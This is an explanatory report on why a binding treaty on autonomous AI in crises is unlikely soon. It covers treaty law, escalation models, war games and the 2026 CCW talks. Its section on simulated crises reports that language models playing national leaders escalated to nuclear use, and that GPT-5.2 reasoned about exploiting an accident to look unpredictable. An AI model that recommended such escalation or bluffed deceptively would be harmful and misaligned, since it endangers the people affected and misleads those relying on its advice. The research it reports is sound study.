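# Agreements on autonomous AI in international crises: why binding ones are unlikely soon, and which arms-control precedents are faster

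## What a binding agreement on AI in crises would be

A binding agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) in international crises would be a treaty, or an instrument with the same legal force, in which governments accept obligations about how they use AI systems when war between them seems possible. No such agreement exists. Armed forces are adopting uncrewed ships and aircraft, software that recommends targets, and programs that navigate computer networks on their own. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed one part of the subject, autonomous weapons, for more than ten years but have not started negotiating a treaty. Governments also have other tools, several of them from the Cold War, that require less of a state and carry milder consequences if ignored.

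### The systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once activated, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A drone that a pilot flies by radio is uncrewed but not autonomous, because the pilot approves its actions.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects a target. The Harpy detects targets by their radar emissions. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts the Harpy among weapons already in service that probably meet some governments' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

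A decision-support system recommends targets, warnings or courses of action to a person who formally decides. For example, a program in an air-defence headquarters might read radar tracks and mark one as a probable missile. An officer still gives the order to fire, so the program is not autonomous in the sense above. But if the officer has ninety seconds and no other information, the program's label may effectively determine the decision. Human control therefore has to mean a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop what a system does, not just formal approval.

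The software agents used in cyber operations are autonomous, though few people would call them weapons. They receive a goal and choose their own steps inside a computer network. An intelligence service might send one to copy sailing schedules from a rival navy's supply system. The agent decides which machines to enter on the way, and one of them could turn out to also carry missile-warning traffic.

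Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, draws a similar distinction between AI that moves things in the physical world and AI that works in the digital one, including AI that shapes what decision-makers believe. The distinction matters for drafting rules because a treaty on autonomous weapons could cover the Harpy but not the radar program or the network agent.

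### What makes a confrontation a crisis

A crisis is a confrontation in which governments think war is possible and have little time to decide. Political scientists use a stricter definition. In the dataset *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a confrontation counts as a crisis only if a state's highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities.

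All of these conditions are perceptions, so a machine can set off a crisis that no government chose if leaders on the other side believe that someone chose it. The same event can also be trivial at one time and dangerous at another. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a drone that accidentally strays across a border, which may have far graver consequences when relations are already tense.

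Time is short for military as well as political reasons. CNAS argues that in naval missile warfare, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and that a smaller fleet can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo. China's land-based missiles would likewise do the most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. Each government therefore has a reason to shoot before it knows what happened, which can lead to inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that neither intended. CNAS concedes that few major wars have started from a chance encounter. Its best example of misreading is the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American crews, misled by bad weather and false radar returns, believed that torpedo boats were attacking them. The attack appears never to have happened, but the United States went on to fight North Vietnam directly.

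States cannot negotiate a treaty in the minutes after a collision, so a rule can help only if it already exists and the crews and duty officers know it.

### How a treaty comes to bind

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it, although a treaty rule can in time become customary law that binds them too.

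An agreement is binding if the governments that made it intended to bind themselves, and its title matters very little. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the governments that adopted the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment meant only to state aspirations. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell the difference. According to its drafting chair (Fife 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*), a clause stating that a text is not legally binding will normally be sufficient, but other clauses may contradict it. For example, a text that disclaims legal force but also sets up a procedure for settling disputes would be hard to classify. The draft is provisional, and the Commission has left the detailed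 indicators for later sessions.

A treaty among many states usually passes through six steps.

1. **Mandate.** The states that run a forum authorise talks, and their wording limits what diplomats may produce. In November 2026, at the conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the UN talks on autonomous weapons take place, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva.
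2. **Negotiation.** Diplomats work out a text. Two governments that want an agreement can start here, since no forum has to give them leave.
3. **Adoption.** The negotiating states fix the text. At an international conference the default is a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, but the same majority can choose another procedure. The CCW works under a consensus rule, so one objecting state can stop a decision.
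4. **Signature.** In most large treaties a signature does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms. It does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not join.
5. **Ratification.** The government formally tells the other states that it consents. The gap between signature and ratification gives it time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.
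6. **Entry into force.** The treaty begins to bind the states that have accepted it. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications first, and some require particular kinds of state to be among them, which gives those states a hold over everyone else. If the text is silent, every negotiating state must consent.

The last two steps can take longer than all the others. A UN conference adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969, but the treaty did not enter into force until 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. A 1986 companion convention on treaties with international organisations had still not entered into force when the United Nations Treaty Collection published its guide in 1999.

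Governments can put a binding agreement into effect without waiting for ratification. They can agree that signature alone will bind them, as is the case with most routine treaties between two states. They can also exchange matching letters, sometimes to avoid a vote in parliament, or apply a treaty provisionally while ratifications come in. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for encounters between US and Soviet warships and aircraft, took effect the day the two countries signed it. Most of the delay in binding agreements comes from the number of states whose consent the text requires and from what each has to do at home, rather than from binding force itself.

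### Promises and confidence-building measures

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. It needs no ratification and can take effect the day the governments announce it.

A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, a channel of contact or an agreed rule of conduct meant to reduce the risk that states misread each other, without limiting their arsenals. CNAS lists four traditional kinds: exchanging information, exchanging observers or inspectors, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and restraining the operations and readiness of forces. The term entered diplomatic language at the 1975 Helsinki conference, where 35 states agreed to notify one another of military activities and let others observe them.

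Confidence-building measures can be legally binding, though writers often treat them as the opposite of a treaty. The term describes what an agreement does, not its legal form. Puscas calls these measures voluntary and non-binding, and most are, but CNAS counts the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which was binding, as one.

Whether an agreement is binding matters most when a state breaks it. A state that violates a treaty commits a legal wrong, so the other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and a serious breach gives them grounds to suspend or end the treaty. No police force enforces these rights, and a great power may decide that it can tolerate the protests. A state that breaks a political commitment harms its reputation and frees its rival to drop the matching promise, but nobody gains a legal claim based on that promise. As Fife noted, states that sign a non-binding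 text remain subject to the ordinary rules of international law.

Whatever the legal form of a confidence-building measure, the main loss when a government breaks it is that its rival stops believing its notifications and starts planning for the worst. India and China had agreed to restrict military forces along their disputed border, but in 2020 their soldiers fought there, with deaths on both sides. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the toll down, because the troops used fists and clubs instead of guns. Since then both sides have regularly violated the agreements, and some Indians regard them as close to meaningless. CNAS also warns that in a crisis, a government may treat the other side's violation as justification for escalating. The violation could then leave both sides worse off than if they had no agreement.

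### Banning, limiting and managing

Public debate about military AI often confuses three aims. A ban forbids states to have or use a type of system. A limit lets them keep it but restricts where, when or how they use it. Incident management tries to stop the damage from growing after something has gone wrong.

A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. States A and B both patrol a disputed strait. One night, the navigation software on an unarmed, uncrewed patrol vessel belonging to A miscalculates the turn of a frigate belonging to B. The vessel rams the frigate and tears open its hull.

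A ban would have had to apply years earlier, when A decided to build the vessel. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the UN's working definition covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and this vessel was only steering to keep its course. A ban on all uncrewed patrol craft would have covered it, but CNAS sees little prospect of serious limits on uncrewed craft in general, because so many armed forces already have them and they have proved effective in combat.

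A limit could have kept the vessel away in the week before the collision. CNAS recommends that governments define possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems, and A and B could extend the idea to unarmed ones. B could check compliance fairly well, since its own radar shows where A's larger vessels are.

The rules for encounters at sea would apply in the last ten minutes. Ships already follow international collision regulations, and many Pacific navies also use a shared code for unplanned encounters. CNAS found that existing maritime safety agreements would have to be amended, or new ones added, to cover uncrewed surface ships. It also proposes a way for these ships to signal that their operators have lost control. The frigate's captain would then know before the impact that nobody was steering.

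Once the hull has been breached, only incident management can help. A's operators may realise within a minute that their software failed, but B's captain does not know this, and a decision-support system on the frigate may be marking A's other vessels as hostile. The two governments need an incident channel, a standing line for reporting and explaining events that AI systems cause. A call could prevent the next shot, but B cannot easily check what A tells it. CNAS judges that an outsider cannot readily verify, for example, whether a craft was sailing by remote control or on its own. B would have more reason to believe A's explanation if B's own receivers had picked up a loss-of-control signal beforehand.

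If A had accepted a duty to report accidents, it would have to hand over an account of the failure in the following weeks. B would have a legal right to demand that account if the duty came from a treaty in force. If it came from a political commitment, B could only ask, and complain in public if A refused.

If A had rammed the frigate on purpose, most of this would no longer apply. Confidence-building measures help when both governments want to avoid a fight, but they do little to restrain one that has decided to risk it. CNAS doubts, for example, that they would have prevented the collision of March 2023, when a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it.

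How soon these rules could be in place depends on the rule and on which governments have to agree. CNAS, which looked only at uncrewed ships and aircraft in the rivalry between the United States and China, allowed five to fifteen years and expected amendments to existing agreements to come first. According to JURIST, campaigners count 98 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. If neither A nor B were among the 98, a treaty ratified by all of them would not bind either government on the night of the collision, but a two-page agreement between A and B would.

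## How autonomous systems could turn an incident into a war

The patrol vessel tore open a hull when it rammed the frigate in the disputed strait, but the collision would lead to war only if someone responded with force. American and Chinese specialists have discussed such cases since October 2019 in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and an American participant has proposed a model of how they unfold.

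### The four phases

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. In the initiation phase, an autonomous system fails, or a government uses one in a way that provokes a rival, knowingly or not. The action is what others can observe, such as a vessel turning or a radar going dead. The effect may be civilian deaths, a damaged power grid or a lost warship. In the response, the harmed state may limit the damage, fight the forces it blames, or retaliate. Its own forces may also rely on AI, so its response can start the sequence again.

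Sisson sorts technical failures into three types. In the first, engineers may be able to identify an error in the AI model, such as a program mistaking fishing boats for patrol craft. In the second, nobody can identify the error, because the model's workings are opaque or the model is malicious. In the third, the model works properly but receives a signal distorted by a natural event, as a solar storm can distort satellite navigation.

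Government uses of autonomous systems fall into four types, depending on whether the machine disrupted or destroyed another system, and whether the government intended this or it happened by accident or without authorisation. Jamming a radar on purpose is intentional disruption. If a local commander exceeds his orders and sends a drone to sink a ship, that is unauthorised destruction.

Many of these causes look alike from the outside. The frigate's captain sees the same vessel approaching whether a solar storm has corrupted its navigation or an admiral has ordered the collision. The rival has to guess what caused the action, often while its effects are still unfolding.

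The model does not show how likely any of this is. Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any category of AI crisis, and Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, adds that there is too little data on AI failures in real military use. The evidence that follows is therefore much weaker on how often escalation would happen than on how it could work.

### A war game in which nothing broke

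In one published war game, the cycle repeated several times. RAND, an American research institute, ran the game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded the largely autonomous forces that China, the United States and American allies might one day have in East Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, described the moves in a December 2020 article.

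China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system advising Chinese commanders. This was intentional disruption in Sisson's terms, but it achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

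China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see the action but could not work out its purpose. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. These operations sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody aboard.

In response, Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and the two allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

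No machine malfunctions in this account. China may have judged that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft would apply pressure at low risk, while its opponents decided that the losses were unacceptable. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on the machines' baffling behaviour and on how psychologically easy it is to attack something uncrewed.

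RAND also compared arrangements that differed in whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were exposed to attack. Escalation was least likely where people made the decisions and machines were exposed, because people had time to intervene and the losses were easier to bear. It was most likely where machines made the decisions and people were exposed. Japan and the United States had chosen roughly the safer arrangement, and China the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left them reacting to Chinese moves, which gives commanders a reason to avoid it. These findings come from one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

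### How machines add to the danger

Speed matters when fighting ends before a person can usefully review it. Cyber and missile defences may have to act without waiting for approval, since the delay would defeat their purpose. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". Beyond that point, governments could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. Some fast systems don't carry this risk, such as a device on an armoured vehicle that destroys an incoming rocket almost instantly and then stops. But an offensive system that goes on to find another target could kill people before either government has met to discuss the first shot.

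Two systems can also escalate by reacting to each other. Suppose two rival navies each have software that counts the other side's patrol drones and launches a tenth more. Ten drones bring out eleven, and eleven bring out about twelve. After eight replies, one navy has more than twenty in the air. If each program launched a tenth fewer instead, the numbers would shrink. Each navy could test its own program and find no fault, because the growth comes from how the two programs interact. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes "flash wars" in its survey of the risks that people attribute to military AI.

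Malfunctions are also hard to tell from attacks. A phone call from A may not settle the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame the software. Sun therefore wants crisis channels to include technical means of checking whether a failure was genuine. He also points out that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A program that disables a satellite link to delay a convoy may also cut off part of a nuclear command system, and the victim would have to decide quickly which effect its rival intended.

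False warnings do their damage by misleading the government that receives them. A program that examined 10,000 harmless radar tracks a day and mistook one in 10,000 for a missile would produce one false alarm a day on average. Officers learn to check these alarms in peacetime, when nearly all are false, but the same alarm may convince them during a crisis, when they already expect an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND worried about commanders ordering strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had been fed wrong information. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, image-recognition software and other tools outside the nuclear command system can also give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

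Human review may not catch the error. Sun observes that in many systems, the human nominally in charge gives little more than formal approval.

Forged messages threaten the communications that governments need to clear up the other problems. A synthetic recording of a defence minister could appear to confirm an attack or call off a ceasefire. Even when a call is genuine, officers who know that voices can be faked may spend its first minutes checking who is speaking. Colin Kahl, another American member of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, proposes that both governments promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate each other's official communications, and agree in advance how to verify text and voice messages.

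A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology is seldom the main cause when deterrence fails, and usually only helps make the failure possible. It judged the risk greatest where several technologies together aggravate existing problems, such as when a false alarm reaches a government that already fears a surprise attack.

### Simulated crises with language models

Most recent experiments use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write answers and choose among options. Researchers ask a model to lead a country or advise its leader in a game played in turns. These experiments can show what a decision-support system might recommend, but they are a poor test of machine speed because no one can attack while a player is deciding.

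Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. In one, Rivera and colleagues assigned countries to agents running on five models, while a separate model worked out the consequences of each day's actions, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The simulations began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but in rare cases most of the models chose extreme violence, including nuclear attacks. In the other study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

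*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) tested three newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

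In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession or giving up. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves whose aftermath could be observed, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

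Payne also built accidents into the rules, so that a model could not be sure whether its opponent had escalated on purpose. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The model was told about the accident, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this could be useful. If one side may use a real accident to bluff, its rival has good reason to distrust its later explanations.

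Three of the 21 games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in Payne's game could only make things worse. Accidents happened 46 times, and some of Payne's totals count them together with the models' own choices. The objection is fair, since a real fault can also stop a weapon from firing. The two games that ended in all-out war by accident also stopped before anyone could explain or apologise, so they don't show whether a phone call would have helped.

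Deadlines had a large effect on one model, GPT-5.2. In games without a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its matches. Restraint in a test without a deadline may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real crisis. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the games cannot fully isolate the effect of time.

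*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, produced less alarming results. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country that the model was advising and the wording of the threat. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

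The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is partly due to what each study counted. Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, whereas Payne counted games with at least one nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, almost half of games that long would include it, which is still well short of 95%.

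The models' inconsistency is the benchmark's more worrying result for anyone planning to use them as advisers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Why the models escalated

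Researchers disagree about whether the aggression comes from the models, their training data or the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat, and private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show how models behave but very little about how human leaders would.

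League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the war games leads AI players to escalate. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let each side set its own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear attack only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while the players in Payne's study chose from a list. They therefore cannot tell which difference between the studies mattered.

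Other results give their suspicion some support. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a concession was usually a losing move. Jensen and colleagues also used a list of options, but there was no score to win, and nuclear use was rare. By contrast, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a scenario where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory over an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that their leaders expected them to win. Five launched in most runs under every condition. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. League and Dawson propose a direct test on a single model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately over a few hundred runs.

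Touchent also found that the language a model reasons in can change its decision. In a scenario where Alpha, the country the model was advising, was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, and in 37% when the prompt, still in English, told it to reason in Japanese. Recommendations also varied by country. Averaged across the models that Jensen and colleagues tested, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, but a government could not assume that the results of a safety test in one language, or for one country, would hold for another.

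Developers have since released newer versions of the three models in Payne's games, so the exact rates are out of date. A more lasting lesson is that a single run with a single prompt is very weak evidence of what a model will recommend in a crisis.

### Whether AI could calm a crisis

Some analysts expect AI to make escalation less likely, because leaders often escalate out of ignorance. A program that compared the patrol vessel's track with thousands of earlier ones might show the frigate's captain within seconds that the movement looked like a steering fault. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, presents AI's main promise as helping people think about escalation and bargaining under great uncertainty. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the American military to use language models to study how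 a conflict could escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions. The forum post that criticised Payne goes further, describing hypothetical treaties that would let an outside AI system veto a human decision to escalate but never start or worsen a conflict.

There is a little evidence for this view. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes how language models assessed a real war as it unfolded. Their assessments were not alarmist by default, and they identified a plausible way the war could widen, in which a stray missile accidentally draws in an alliance. But assessing a war from outside is easier than advising one of the parties, and a sensible assessment helps only if the people in charge believe it.

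AI could also raise the danger by working well. The experts Defense One reported on worried that faster and more accurate intelligence analysis would convince countries that a rival could find their nuclear forces, and push them into drastic steps to protect those forces.

No public evidence shows that any government lets a language model decide whether to go to war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of machines launching missiles has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. One of these may be bad advice from a model. Jensen and colleagues expect that models could shape the assessments and options that reach leaders, even where a person makes the final choice. An officer under time pressure might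 ask the model only once, and so would not see that a second run could have suggested a conventional threat instead of a nuclear one.

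## Why the United Nations talks have not produced a treaty

The United Nations has a standing forum for only one kind of system that could escalate a crisis, autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In November 2026 the convention's members decided to draft an instrument over the next two years, but they did not agree that it would be a treaty.

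### How one state can stop a decision

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. The parties have since added Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, and Protocol V, on munitions left behind after a war. A state chooses which protocols to accept, so it can belong to the convention without joining a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add it as another protocol.

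Review conferences, held about every five years, set the direction of work. Between conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons. Despite the group's name, its members speak for their governments, and any party can send a delegation.

The chair puts a proposal to the room and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, it passes without a vote, but a single objection blocks it. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, blames the practice of treating consensus as unanimity, which gives every state a veto.

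A state can veto a protocol at each stage. The expert group must work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2022), so a state that dislikes a protocol can object to the agenda, the experts' report, the mandate for negotiations and finally the protocol itself. It also has little to lose if a meeting fails, because the existing law stays in place without new rules.

The default rule for treaty conferences requires a two-thirds majority, which would be 86 votes if all 128 parties to the CCW voted. The campaigners' list has 98 states, but some may not belong to the CCW, and some are only open to negotiating a treaty and might not vote for one.

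Consensus also has a practical advantage. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a text that none of them blocked would be more likely to govern the weapons they build. A majority could adopt stricter rules but could not make those five governments accept them.

### The talks from 2013 to September 2026

The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the formal expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One of them is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

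The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, failed to agree on steps towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, blamed a minority of states that were already investing heavily in autonomous weapons, including the United States and Russia. The parties set aside only ten days for the subject in 2022. Russia blocked the first session, in March, as the coalition reported in *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022).

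In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties wanted a report by the end of 2026, preferably a year earlier.

The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations on. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

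While the draft gained support, the parties' annual meetings were barely functioning. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates for 2026.

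The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nearly 130 countries could agree to it partly because it left the hardest question open. The draft report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue, according to another United Nations transcript.

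### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to begin negotiating a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had asked for binding rules within a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo supported that call.

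The day before the opening, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak, and that the dispute could take up a day or more.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, kept observers out, and held up formal negotiations all week. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), delegates continued informally to get around the veto. They had done the same in 2024. Informal talks let diplomats exchange drafts, but any decision still had to return to the formal conference, where Russia could object again.

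Russia also opposed the substance, arguing that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. Jurist reports that Russia cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it wanted the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most of the participating governments replied that existing law was not designed for automated targeting.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after its defence department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peru proposed a two-year process, the length the conference eventually chose.

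The main European military powers did not join the seven. Two EU diplomats named Britain among the states that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a text that was only partly binding, according to Stanciuc. Germany argued for an "international instrument", which could mean either a treaty or a set of guidelines. Opposition to a binding protocol thus extended well beyond Russia. Even if Russia had withdrawn every objection, the United States or any other opponent could still have blocked a mandate to negotiate one.

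By Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). In the final hours, four of the seven sponsors (Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria) softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat said they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

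### What the parties decided

Under the decision, which Løvold quotes, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The group will work through 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. The parties will not decide until the drafting is over whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group may recommend either.

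The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, acknowledged that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he described the task as working out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which lawful weapons states could still regulate.

The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023. The experts were then to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to draft the instrument itself. But the parties still require the group to agree by consensus and have still not settled the legal form, and both conditions slowed the earlier work. Løvold warns that delaying tactics at a future meeting could still hold up the instrument's adoption as a binding protocol.

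The group may not have much time. It had two five-day sessions in 2026. At that rate, it would have 20 working days over two years to write an instrument whose basic premise the leading military powers have not accepted.

### A step forward or a lost opportunity

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland argues that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, so the outcome should be compared with no decision at all. This is a reasonable standard, since a review conference in 2021 ended without a decision.

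The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described the result as a "watered-down mandate". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen either positively or negatively, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow".

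Both sides describe the decision accurately, but one compares it with the talks so far and the other with the need for rules that bind a rival in a crisis. The parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but they have not yet agreed to any binding rules, and every state can still stop the work in 2028. The lack of binding rules matters more for crisis planning, because a navy cannot rely on a mandate to draft them.

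### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules win easily in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2024, 161 states backed a resolution urging the CCW's members to finish their work as soon as possible, according to Stop Killer Robots. Three voted against it in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In November 2025, the committee adopted the next resolution on the subject by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

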